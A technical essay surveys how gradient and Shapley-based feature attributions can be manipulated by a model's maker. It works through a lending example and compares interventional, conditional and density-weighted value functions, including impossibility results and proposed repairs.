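The bound adds little unless d is much smaller than D/4, because an explanation of all zeros already has a mean squared error of at most ¼ from any allowed target. It also applies in the theorem's own coordinates, which are not the original features. Suppose all D features always have equal values, so that d = 1, and the model is half their sum. Raising all the features together moves along the data, so the slopes of any model that agrees with this one must add up to D/2. If the target is −½ for every feature, no such model can get its mean squared error below 1, far above 1/D. A maker can add a great deal to an explanation, but she can't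 reverse an effect that shows up among real cases. The theorem still holds in its own coordinates, but only because the scaling shrinks the whole explanation until the one fixed slope fits between −½ and ½.

The proof covers the plain gradient, input times gradient, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives the same numbers as input times gradient in ReLU networks. Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and for this method the proof requires the off-data coordinates to be nonzero, which shifting the data can ensure. Anders and colleagues extend the result to Integrated Gradients only for logistic regression on flat data, where that method reduces to input times gradient.

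Their experiments tested whether real networks could come close to what the theorem allows, and these did include Integrated Gradients. They used three datasets of small images, with a picture of the number 42 as the target explanation. The manipulated networks' explanations scored about 0.8 for similarity to that picture, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and on clothing, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on colour photographs, so the networks' outputs closely matched those of the original networks but were not identical. A single manipulated network was enough to make the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients all give misleading explanations.

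### A tax feature that hides gender

Anders and colleagues also give an example from lending. A bank scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. It then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for everyone, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes.

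Suppose we compare a woman whose income is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a man whose income is 0.6. For a score that is a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values both multiply each weight by the change in its feature:

| Feature | Original score | Hostile score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Income | −0.01 | −40.01 |
| Taxes | 0 | +40 |
| Total | −1.81 | −1.81 |

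The bank couldn't change the attribution for gender, because real applicants can differ in gender alone and the two models' scores must agree on all of them. It could only make the other attributions so large that gender looks trivial. In absolute value, gender makes up 99% of the total in the original attributions and about 2% in the hostile ones. A letter that listed the largest negative attribution would give her income as the reason.

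### What completeness adds

Completeness imposes only one equation on the D numbers in an attribution, so a complete method isn't necessarily much harder to mislead than the gradient, which isn't complete.

Suppose we apply Integrated Gradients to one applicant x with a baseline x′, both on the data. Assume x and x′ differ in every feature, the data form a closed set (one that includes its own boundary), and some point on the straight line between x and x′ is off the data. The maker wants to change the attributions by b1, …, bD. Completeness requires these changes to add up to zero, because f(x) and f(x′) are fixed.

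Any such changes are possible. Let ψ be a smooth function that is positive on a stretch of the line away from the data and zero on all the data. Let c be its average along the line, and set ui = bi / (c × (xi − x′i)). Now add this function to f:

h(z) = ψ(z) × Σ ui (zi − x′i).

ψ is zero on the data, so the outputs there don't change. On the line, zi − x′i equals t(xi − x′i), so the sum becomes t × (b1 + … + bD)/c, which is zero, so the outputs there don't change either. But the slope of h in feature i on the line is ψ × ui. Integrated Gradients averages this slope along the line to get c × ui, then multiplies by xi − x′i to get bi.

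Completeness thus leaves D − 1 numbers free, or 199 for a model with two hundred features. The maker can also make h as small as she likes at every input by confining ψ to a thin tube around the line. Comparing the two models' outputs would then show almost no difference, on or off the data. The construction also works for any finite list of applicants whose lines from the baseline meet the same condition and don't overlap.

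The count changes with the conditions:

- **Some features equal their baseline values.** These features always receive zero, so if k features differ, k − 1 numbers are free.
- **The baseline is off the data.** The maker can then change f(x′) as well, so completeness doesn't fix even the sum, and all D numbers are free. An examiner can limit this by checking the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues already recommend that developers choose a baseline with an output near zero.
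- **The whole line is on the data.** If the data fill a flat region with d dimensions, only D − d numbers are free. In the tax example that leaves one, the factor of 1,000.

The last case would apply to the lender if its three features could take any value from 0 to 1, still with x1 = x3. The line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) would then lie on the data, and Integrated Gradients would give the savings account exactly zero in every smooth model that agreed with the honest one on the data. Baseline Shapley values would still use the impossible row (1, 0, 0).

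For baseline Shapley values, the maker changes the model's output on composite inputs instead of along a line. Raising the output by c on the composite in which only feature i has switched from its baseline value adds c/D to that feature's attribution and subtracts c/(D(D − 1)) from each of the others. If all D of these composites are off the data, the maker can combine such changes to produce any shift in the attributions that sums to zero. Limits on the output restrict how large a shift the maker can produce, as they did with the savings account.

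Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that classifiers could decide real cases by race or gender while two popular attribution tools usually ranked a harmless feature first. The tools were LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. SHAP was harder to mislead when two harmless features shared the credit. The researchers attributed this to completeness, which tends to spread credit over several features. This spreading makes it harder to push one particular feature to the top of the list, but it can also give credit to features that deserve none.

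In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) compare ordinary completeness to a ledger that balances but may contain hidden offsetting transactions. They propose a further condition, that the absolute values of the attributions add up to the absolute change in output. The hostile tax score fails this test because the absolute values of its attributions add up to 81.81, while its output changes by 1.81. The majority model passes because its three attributions of one third add up to its output change of one.

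The condition also rules out accurate attributions. If f = x1 − x2 and both features rise from 0 to 1, the output doesn't change, yet every path method attributes 1 to x1 and −1 to x2. Salek and Enguehard propose meeting their condition with paths that avoid a model's steep regions, but this example shows that no choice of path can meet it for every model.

### Projecting explanations onto the data

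The repair that Anders and colleagues propose follows from their proof. At a real input, they split the gradient into a part along the data and a part at right angles to it, then discard the second part. Models that agree on the data have equal slopes along it, so their projected gradients are equal. In the tax example, the original and hostile weights both become 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, and gender again makes up most of the total.

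Projection can violate the dummy axiom. The original score ignored taxes, so the axiom required a weight of zero, but projection gave taxes a nonzero weight. The same thing happens to the lender's honest model if we take the plane x1 = x3 as the data's directions. The projected gradient is (½, 0, ½), which gives half the credit to an address field that the model never uses. No other projection could avoid this, because the models f = x1 and f = x3 agree on every real applicant, so a method that depends only on behaviour on the data must give them equal attributions. Completeness and the dummy axiom together require different ones, (1, 0, 0) for f = x1 and (0, 0, 1) for f = x3.

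The projection worked well on images. Anders and colleagues first manipulated networks so that their ordinary explanations were misleading. After projection, the explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked similar again. They then built networks specifically to make the projected explanations misleading. Even with more aggressive manipulation, the projected explanations resembled the target much less than the unprojected ones had. They were also less noisy, which makes sense if the part that projection discards is largely an accident of training.

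To do this they had to estimate which directions run along the data. For images of digits and clothing, they fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through each image and its nearest neighbours. Their colour photographs differed too much from one another for this method, so they derived the directions from autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Their argument that an autoencoder yields the right directions is rigorous only if it reconstructs every image perfectly. Sarpong and Commey make the same complaint about methods that keep queries on the data, because these methods need an additional model that someone must validate. If the lender supplies that model, it can also choose one that favours itself.

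Integrated Gradients poses a further difficulty, because most points on its straight line aren't real inputs and so have no data directions of their own. Anders and colleagues use the directions at the applicant's own input for the whole line, and report that this makes explanations more robust in practice. Their proof that the original and hostile explanations match requires the baseline and every point in between to be on the data. When they aren't, projection may have no effect. The majority model's gradient along the line is (2t − 2t²) × (1, 1, 1), which already points along the plane x1 = x3, so projecting onto that plane changes nothing and the savings account still receives a third of the attribution.

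An explanation can point along the data and still be worthless. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) note in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that a random vector along the data would pass a test for this while having nothing to do with the model. Such a vector would probably also look convincing, because when they asked people which part of an attribution looked more structured, people chose the part along the data over the remainder in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the remainder.

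The same study shows that much of a gradient can lie off the data even when nobody has manipulated the model. For images of digits that had 1,024 pixels but varied in only 10 dimensions, the part of the gradient along the data averaged 0.31 of its length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Training the network to withstand small adversarial changes to its inputs raised the figure to 0.68. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues also proved that ordinary training can produce a classifier that makes no errors on test data, yet whose gradient points along the data in nearly half of all cases and at right angles to it in nearly half. An examiner who finds that a gradient points mostly off the data therefore can't conclude that the model's maker intended to mislead her.

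## 2019 to 2021: what it means for a feature to be absent

A Shapley value depends on what a model outputs when some features are absent, but a model can't run on a row with blank fields, so the blanks must be filled. Baseline Shapley values fill them from one fixed row, which gave the savings account a third of the credit for the lender's hostile model. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers argued over two other rules, both of which fill the blanks from the data. The dispute remains unresolved, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still described the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

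### Overwriting and matching

Let x be the applicant, S the set of features that count as present, and X a random past applicant. E stands for an average over past applicants.

- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ]. Take a past applicant, overwrite the fields in S with x's values, and run the model.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X matches x on S ]. Keep only the past applicants who already have x's values in S, and average their outputs.

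Overwriting can produce rows that nobody could submit. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the examples of a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic and a birth date after graduation. Matching uses only rows already in the data. The two rules agree when the features are independent, because matching on some fields then gives no information about the others.

In the lender's data, x1 (the address on the form) always equals x3 (the address on file), and the four possible rows are equally likely. For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1), the rules give these values of v(S):

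| Present features | Hostile, interventional | Honest, interventional | Either model, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the row for x1, overwriting that field with 1 turns the past applicant (0, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0), for which the hostile model outputs 0. It outputs 1 for the other three past applicants after the same change, so the average is 3/4. The conditional rule uses only applicants who gave a favoured address, and both models approve all of them.

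With three features, Shapley's formula gives weight 1/3 to what a feature adds to the empty coalition, 1/6 to what it adds to each single feature, and 1/3 to what it adds to the other two together. In the hostile model under the interventional rule, the savings account x2 adds 1/4 to x1 alone, 1/4 to x3 alone, and nothing otherwise. It therefore receives 1/24 + 1/24 = 2/24. The full results are:

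| Model and rule | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, interventional | 5/24 | 2/24 | 5/24 |
| Honest, interventional | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile, conditional | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Honest, conditional | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each row adds up to 1/2, the difference between this applicant's output and the average. Averaging over past applicants cuts the savings account's share of the hostile model's total from a third to a sixth but does not eliminate it. The conditional rule eliminates it and gives the two models equal attributions. It also assigns half the credit to the address on file, which the honest model does not use.

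The interventional figures come from drawing all the absent fields from the same past applicant, so x1 and x3 still agree when both are absent. Janzing and colleagues define the rule this way. If the analyst drew each absent field separately, every feature of the hostile model would receive 1/6. Sundararajan and Najmi show that separate draws can also change the sum of the attributions. Suppose x1 and x2 are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise, and f = x1·x2. The average output is 1/2 with joint draws and 1/4 with separate ones, so the attributions for (1, 1) add up to 1/2 and 3/4 respectively.

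The conditional rule gave the savings account no credit only because having an account was independent of an applicant's address. Suppose instead that half of all applicants have an account, and that three quarters of account holders have a favoured address but only a quarter of the other applicants do. Knowing x2 = 1 then raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4, and the conditional values become (5/24, 2/24, 5/24) for both models. The hostile model received the same values under the interventional rule. An examiner who saw them without knowing the rule couldn't tell a model that responds to savings accounts on impossible rows from an honest model in a district where more people have savings accounts.

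### Three requirements that cannot all hold

An examiner might reasonably want an attribution method to satisfy three conditions: completeness, the dummy axiom, and equal attributions for any two models that agree on the data. The third is stronger than implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions only for models that agree on every possible input. If two features determine each other in the data, no method can satisfy all three conditions.

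Completeness and the dummy axiom conflict with the requirement that a feature receive the same credit in models that agree on the data. The models f = x1 and g = x3, which ruled out a perfect projection earlier, prove this. For an applicant whose output differs from the baseline output, the two axioms give x1 the whole difference in f and none of it in g. But f and g agree on the data, so x1 should receive the same credit in both.

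The proof doesn't rely on linearity, symmetry or Shapley values, so it applies to Integrated Gradients and any future method. It also works when the dependence between features runs only one way. For example, a postcode determines a district, but not the reverse. One model could read the district field, and another could look up the district from the postcode. They would agree on every real applicant while using different fields, and the same contradiction would follow. Lenders' data contain many such fields because lenders compute some fields from others, such as the ratio of debt to income.

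Both halves of this argument have been published. Janzing and colleagues' example of two features that always agree proves that conditional values can credit a feature the model ignores. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, note that conditional values are equal for any two models that agree on the data, whereas interventional values can differ. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives a related result. When a model predicts the data perfectly, the plausible requirement that each feature matter as much to the model as it does to the data forces every importance score to zero.

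In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a related theorem about rankings, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. When features are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features all at once. The theorem also starts from equally good models that rely on different features, but it involves no intent to mislead. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio can each rank first in about half of twenty retrained models, so the main reason given in a denial letter would depend on a random seed.

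One solution is to treat the two addresses as a single player, always present or absent together, and not divide the credit between them. Every composite row in the lender's example then describes a possible applicant, and the interventional rule gives the pair 1/2 and the savings account 0 for both models. Adding up the separate features' numbers by theme afterwards would still leave the savings account with 2/24. Grouping works only if the examiner knows which fields belong together. A ratio would have to be grouped with both fields used to calculate it, and with two hundred overlapping facts about each applicant, she might end up with very few groups.

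If the features stay separate, she has to give up one of the requirements. The interventional rule violates equal treatment of models that agree on the data, and the conditional rule violates the dummy axiom.

### The case for overwriting

Janzing and colleagues base their case on the difference between setting a value and observing it. If we observe a favoured address on an applicant's form, we also learn what the credit file contains, but typing that address into the form doesn't change the file. An explanation of a model should describe what its inputs do, so it should be based on setting values. Since they consider only causes inside the computer, the average output after setting some fields is exactly the interventional v(S).

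SHAP's creators defined v(S) by the conditional rule. Because this was hard to compute, they assumed that features are independent and used the interventional rule as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued instead that the conditional definition was wrong and that v(S) should be defined by the interventional rule.

Their experiments are weaker evidence. They tested linear models, some on simulated data and some on smartphone sensor readings, and defined a feature's correct attribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But for a linear model, that standard is the formula for the interventional value, so the experiments measured how much the two rules differ and couldn't show which is right.

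Sundararajan and Najmi add an example in which a conditional value has the wrong sign. Let f = 100x + y, and let the data consist of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. The attribution to y is about 16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). Raising y therefore turns its attribution from positive to negative, although the output always rises with y. The sign changes because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, which makes it evidence of a high score. An applicant who lowered y because of the −8 would reduce her score.

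Conditional values are complete and linear if the list of features stays fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi list linearity as another axiom that these values break, but their example changes the list between models. Their data are (1, 1) and (1, 2), each nearly half the time, and very rarely (5, 5), which is the input they explain. With both x and y as features, the conditional rule gives each of them 11.25 for the model y², 2 for the model x, and 13.25 for the sum x + y², as linearity requires. Sundararajan and Najmi found a mismatch because they explained y² with y as the only feature and x with x as the only feature.

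### The case for staying on the data

Frye and colleagues answer that the features a model uses depend partly on how somebody happened to write it. If gender can be worked out exactly from the other features, anyone can rewrite a model that uses gender as one that doesn't, with the same output for every real person. The interventional value for gender is zero in the rewritten model, although its decisions are exactly as biased as before. The conditional value doesn't change, and Frye and colleagues describe conditional values as measuring a model's dependence on the information in a feature.

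They tested this with a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. A second network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its average interventional value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for the two networks.

In another test, they knew the right explanation in advance. They generated points with twenty features, each a noisy copy of the same hidden yes-or-no value. In 1% of the points, the first five features copied the opposite value, and a detector learned to identify these outliers without error. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds when there was more. They failed because overwriting mixes features from two points, which can create an outlier even when both points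 are normal. Conditional values failed far less often, though they were computed from exact probabilities, which a lender never has.

Conditional values also have a clear meaning when a model is very accurate. Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes/no facts about their drug use, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those facts. The average gain in accuracy from adding a fact matched that fact's conditional value in a single model trained on all ten.

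An examiner looking for discrimination may want an attribution method that can credit a variable the model doesn't use. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) considers redlining, the practice of refusing service to certain neighbourhoods, by an algorithm that doesn't read the protected variable. Baseline Shapley values always give that variable zero. The paper proposes cohort Shapley values, which average over observed people similar to the person being explained and can credit a variable that wasn't in the training data. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) compared eight methods. Cohort Shapley was one of only two that could credit an unused variable, and one of only two that never used unobserved data.

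However, the conditional rule lets a hostile maker reduce a field's attribution without changing the model. If the inputs to the lender's honest model included eight more fields that copy the address, ten fields would share the credit and each would receive 1/20 instead of 1/4, even if the model read none of the new fields. Adding up the attributions by theme would undo the dilution if the examiner recognised all ten fields as addresses.

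### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. They recommend overwriting for finding out how a particular model behaves, and matching for using the model to learn about the world.

To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a model to predict defaults from an online lending site's records, then ranked each applicant's features by both rules. Going down each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. But for this kind of model, a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature moves to its average, so the interventional ranking was guaranteed to do at least as well as the other.

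For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because those values also credit informative genes that the model skipped. A biologist choosing which genes to test next would want those genes credited. Chen and colleagues conclude that the dummy axiom isn't always desirable.

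They also fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The conditional rule gave body mass index credit even though the model didn't use it, and the other features' credit fell when they added it to the features being explained. They think this could help detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through others that correlate with it.

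By this reasoning, a denial letter should use the interventional rule, since the law requires reasons that the lender actually scored. That works for an honest lender, but for the hostile model it puts the savings account back in the letter with an attribution of 2/24. The conditional rule would remove the savings account, but it would name the address in the credit file as a reason even if the lender never scored it. An examiner can use the explanation's purpose to judge which error would be worse, but she still has to risk one of them.

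"Intervention" has more than one meaning. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, contrast Janzing and colleagues' version with one that accounts for how real-world features affect each other. Under the second version, if an applicant moved house, her credit file would change too, so v(S) would depend on a causal model of those features as well as on f. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values fail as explanations in general, and advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

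### Choosing the baseline

A single baseline has some of the same problems. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it useful that a feature equal to its baseline value receives zero attribution. If a lender sets the baseline age to the applicant's own, the explanation will leave out age and focus on things she can change.

A lender can use the same freedom to hide a reason. The bank score described earlier has a weight of 0.9 on gender. Gender received −1.8 when we compared a woman with a man, but it receives zero if the bank compares her with another woman, even though the model is unchanged. By contrast, the maker of the hostile majority model needs a baseline without a savings account. Against (0, 1, 0), which includes one, the approved applicant's savings account receives nothing and the two addresses receive half each.

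Baselines often lie off the data, where the model's maker controls the output. Yeh and colleagues note that analysts often use the average of the data, which for the lender is (½, ½, ½). No applicant matches this average, because each one either has a savings account or doesn't, so the maker can set the output there to 0. A refused applicant's attributions then add up to zero, as if there were nothing to explain. An interventional value function with joint draws prevents this, because v(∅) is then the average output for real applicants. Whoever chooses the background sample, the set of past applicants used in that average, can still bias the result.

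### When nobody else matches

The conditional rule requires past applicants who match x on every field in S. There are plenty when S has three yes/no fields, but when S includes a field such as income to the nearest cent, the only match may be the applicant herself.

The application number is an extreme case. Suppose the lender's data include it but the honest model ignores it. Each number belongs to one person in the records, so matching on it picks out her row and her output. The form's address, the file's address and the application number each reveal the decision completely, and the conditional rule gives them 1/6 each, so the one field that decides the loan gets the same credit as a number the model ignores.

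Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that if every one of the applicant's values is unique, all features receive equal credit, whatever the model does. This happens because whichever feature comes first in the order of arrival is enough to identify her, so it receives credit for the whole difference. They demonstrated the problem with a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten measurements. Conditional values computed from the data gave credit to the seven unused measurements, and after the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten received identical attributions. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no clear way to decide that.

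Yeh and colleagues give an example with three independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is f = 10x1 − 10x2, and the input is (3, −3, 10), so the output is 60. Because the features are independent, the true conditional values v({x1}), v({x2}) and v({x3}) are 30, 30 and 0. An analyst who doesn't know the distribution might estimate it by placing a small bell curve around each data point. But x3 = 10 is so far from the other data that the only point near it is the input being explained. The estimate of v({x3}) is therefore close to 60 instead of 0, while the estimate of v({x1}) is correct at about 30. Any two features together give about 60, so Shapley's formula returns roughly 15, 15 and 30, giving x3, which the model ignores, as much credit as the other two features combined.

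More data may or may not solve this. Yeh and colleagues compared the unused feature's credit with the average credit of the two used ones:

| How the analyst estimates the conditional average | Credit of x3 relative to x1 and x2 |
|---|---|
| Exact matches in the data | Equal |
| Sampling from the smoothed distribution | Higher with about 1,000 points, near zero with more than 10,000 |
| A second model that predicts the output from partial rows | Still higher with 100,000 points |

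Baseline and interventional values gave x3 little credit with only ten points.

Frye and colleagues had proposed the second model in the last row, and it worked well on their drug data, with a mean squared error of 0.0441 against 0.0436 for the best possible estimate. The data held ten yes/no answers per person, so many people matched exactly. Yeh and colleagues prove that a second model that fits a finite dataset as closely as possible reproduces the averages over exact matches. It therefore has the same fault as those averages whenever matches are rare, though Yeh and colleagues concede that a strongly constrained model might not. Frye and colleagues' other method generates plausible values for the missing fields. When Yeh and colleagues tried it on photographs, it also altered pixels it should have held fixed; for example, it changed the colour of a truck.

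Conditional values are hard to compute even when the distribution is known. When they are estimated from data, a lack of matches distorts them most for unusual people. An applicant with ordinary income and debt has many near neighbours in the lender's records, but someone with one extreme value has none, so the estimated conditional rule will tend to credit that value whether or not the model uses it.

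## 2022: a robustness axiom and the value function it singles out

Yeh and colleagues found that rare cases cause a problem besides the lack of matching applicants. Even if an examiner knows the data distribution exactly, a model's maker can greatly change conditional values by altering the model only on rare inputs. Baseline values have this weakness too, and they also depend on inputs that never occur. Yeh and colleagues made resistance to such changes an axiom, added six others, and proved that only one value function satisfies all seven. This function multiplies the model's output by the density of the data.

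### Changes weighted by density

The density p(x) measures how common inputs near x are. For yes/no features, it is the probability of the row x. A value function is *strongly T-robust* if the following holds for any two models f1 and f2:

if |f1(x) − f2(x)| × p(x) ≤ ε at every input x, then |v1(S) − v2(S)| ≤ T × ε for every coalition S.

When ε is 0.01, the models may differ by 0.01 where the density is 1, by 1 where it is 0.01, and by any amount where it is zero.

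Baseline values fail this condition in the lender's example. The honest and hostile models differ only on rows with probability zero, so ε is 0 and v(S) should be the same for both. But when only x1 is present, the composite row is (1, 0, 0), where the honest model outputs 1 and the hostile model outputs 0.

Conditional values pass in that example, with T = 4, because every row that can occur has probability 1/4. They fail when some inputs are extremely rare. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let f1 = x1. Let f2 be the same model with 1 added whenever x2 is at least 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million cases. Among the affected inputs, (0, 5) has the highest density, about 0.0000006, so that is ε. For an applicant at (0, 5), v({x2}) is the average output among people with x2 = 5, which is 0 under f1 and 1 under f2. T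 would have to be at least 1.7 million, and for any larger T, the values fail again if the threshold is moved far enough out. Yeh and colleagues prove the failure with a similar pair of models.

This happens because a conditional average adds up f × p over everyone who matches the applicant on S, then divides by the density of the matching values. The density of x2 = 5 is about 0.0000015, so the division multiplies the tiny weighted change by roughly 670,000.

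This example is less worrying than the lender's hostile model because the change from f1 to f2 raises the output for the applicant at (0, 5) herself, so x2 deserves its new credit. To change conditional values, a model's maker has to change the output for an applicant who could exist.

The axiom also conflicts with ordinary completeness. Suppose a maker raises the output by 1 for one applicant x and changes nothing else, so that ε = p(x). Completeness requires v(N) − v(∅) to rise by 1. Under robustness, each of the two terms can change by at most T × p(x), so the difference can't rise by 1 if p(x) is below 1/(2T). A strongly robust value function therefore can't account fully for the output of a sufficiently rare applicant.

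Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) are more favourable to conditional values in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They prove that v(S) changes by no more than the largest difference between the two models at any input that the data can produce. Models that agree on the data therefore get the same values, a property they call strong implementation invariance. Their result is consistent with the failure above, because a bell curve gives every input some density and their bound doesn't shrink when a change affects only rare people. An examiner worried about impossible rows can rely on the conditional rule if she can calculate it. Yeh and colleagues' objection matters only if she is also worried about changes that affect one real applicant in a million.

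### Seven axioms for a value function

Yeh and colleagues' axioms apply one step earlier than Shapley's, to the choice of v, and they treat the model f and the density p as a pair:

- **Linearity.** A weighted sum of models has the same weighted sum of values, and so does a weighted sum of densities.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features changes neither f nor p, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, then adding either one to a coalition has the same effect.
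- **Dummy.** If neither f nor p varies with feature i, adding i to a coalition doesn't change v.
- **Null player.** v(∅) depends only on f(x′) and p(x′), the output and density at the baseline.
- **Efficiency.** v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
- **Set relevance.** v(S) depends only on f and p at inputs that share the applicant's values in S.
- **Robustness.** v is strongly T-robust for some T.

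The dummy axiom is now much weaker. It guarantees zero credit to a feature the model ignores only if all of the feature's values are equally likely, whatever the other features are. The savings account feature in the lender's model qualifies if exactly half of applicants have an account regardless of address, but not if 60% do. A feature with an unlimited range, such as one that follows a bell curve, can never qualify, because a constant positive density over an infinite range would have an infinite total. The change leaves very few features with a guarantee of zero credit, though Yeh and colleagues present it as taking the data into account.

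### Why only f times p survives

The theorem says that a value function satisfies all seven axioms exactly when

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) × p(x on S, x′ elsewhere).

Yeh and colleagues call the resulting attributions Joint Baseline Shapley values. The composite input is the same one that baseline Shapley values use, and the proof that nothing else works is short:

1. By set relevance, v(S) stays the same if we replace f and p with versions that always read the applicant's values for the features in S, whatever the input contains.
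2. The new versions don't vary with any feature in S. The dummy axiom therefore lets us remove those features from the coalition one at a time, until v(S) equals v(∅) for the new versions.
3. By the null-player axiom, v(∅) depends only on the new versions at the baseline, which are the original f and p at the composite input.
4. By linearity, doubling either number doubles v, so v(S) = C × f × p for some constant C.
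5. Efficiency sets C to 1.

The proof doesn't use symmetry or robustness, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that neither is needed. Robustness follows from the other axioms because v1(S) − v2(S) equals (f1 − f2) × p at one composite input. This difference can't exceed ε, so T = 1 is enough.

Step 4 is the main step, and it depends on the wording of the linearity axiom. The paper's main text allows any non-negative weights on the densities, so doubling p must double v. Its appendix requires the weights to add up to 1, as they do when two groups of applicants are mixed. Under the appendix's version, the ordinary baseline value function, which ignores p, satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy, null player and set relevance. Only efficiency and robustness exclude it, and efficiency already contains the product f × p. The theorem is correct under the main text's wording, but its axioms already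 assume that an explanation should be proportional to density, which a reader could doubt.

Taufiq and colleagues object that the robustness axiom covers too few changes. Suppose a maker changes the model only outside a region that holds 99% of the data. At an input x that is rare but possible, she can raise the output by K/p(x), with K as large as she likes. If x is one of the composites, f × p there rises by K. This matters for a model that predicts sums of money, but it matters little for approvals or probabilities, because changing an output between 0 and 1 can't move f × p by more than p(x).

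### The majority model again

For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), the hostile model gives these values:

| Present features | Composite row | Probability | Hostile output | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 1) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
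| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | (1, 1, 1) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

A coalition is worth 1/4 if it contains both addresses, and 0 otherwise. The two addresses split that amount equally, so the attributions are (1/8, 0, 1/8). The savings account, which had a third of the credit under baseline Shapley values, now has none.

The honest model receives the same attributions, because multiplying by p removes every row on which the models differ. The credit-file address therefore gets 1/8 even though the honest model doesn't use it. Like conditional values, Joint Baseline Shapley gives up the original dummy axiom so that models that agree on the data get the same attributions. It also gives up completeness, but it limits how much changing a model's output on rare inputs can change the attributions.

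The savings account's attribution of zero also depends on the data distribution. In the earlier variation, where account holders are more likely to have a favoured address, (1, 1, 1) has probability 3/8 and (1, 0, 1) has 1/8. The attributions become (7/48, 4/48, 7/48) for both models, which gives the savings account 22% of the total. That feature never affects the honest model's output, but it gets credit because having an account makes this applicant's row more common.

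Including an application number in the records distorts the attributions more. Every composite row except the applicant's own and the baseline's then combines one person's number with another's details, so its probability is zero. The whole value appears only when all four features are present, so each feature, including the application number and the savings account, receives a quarter of it.

### What the attributions add up to

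Joint Baseline Shapley values add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′) instead of the difference between two scores. In the lender's example, f(x)p(x) is the share of all applicants who have exactly these feature values and are approved. More generally, Yeh and colleagues note that if f gives the true probability of an outcome, then f × p is the joint density of that outcome and the features. The sum therefore measures how much more common it is to have the applicant's values and be approved than to have the baseline values and be approved.

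That quantity can differ from zero even when the model's output is the same for the applicant and the baseline. In the district where account holders tend to have favoured addresses, the honest model approves both the applicant (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (1, 0, 1), with an output of 1 for each. The attributions still sum to 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, all of it assigned to the savings account, the only feature in which the two differ. Even if a model gave everyone the same score, the attributions would be nonzero whenever the applicant was more or less common than the baseline.

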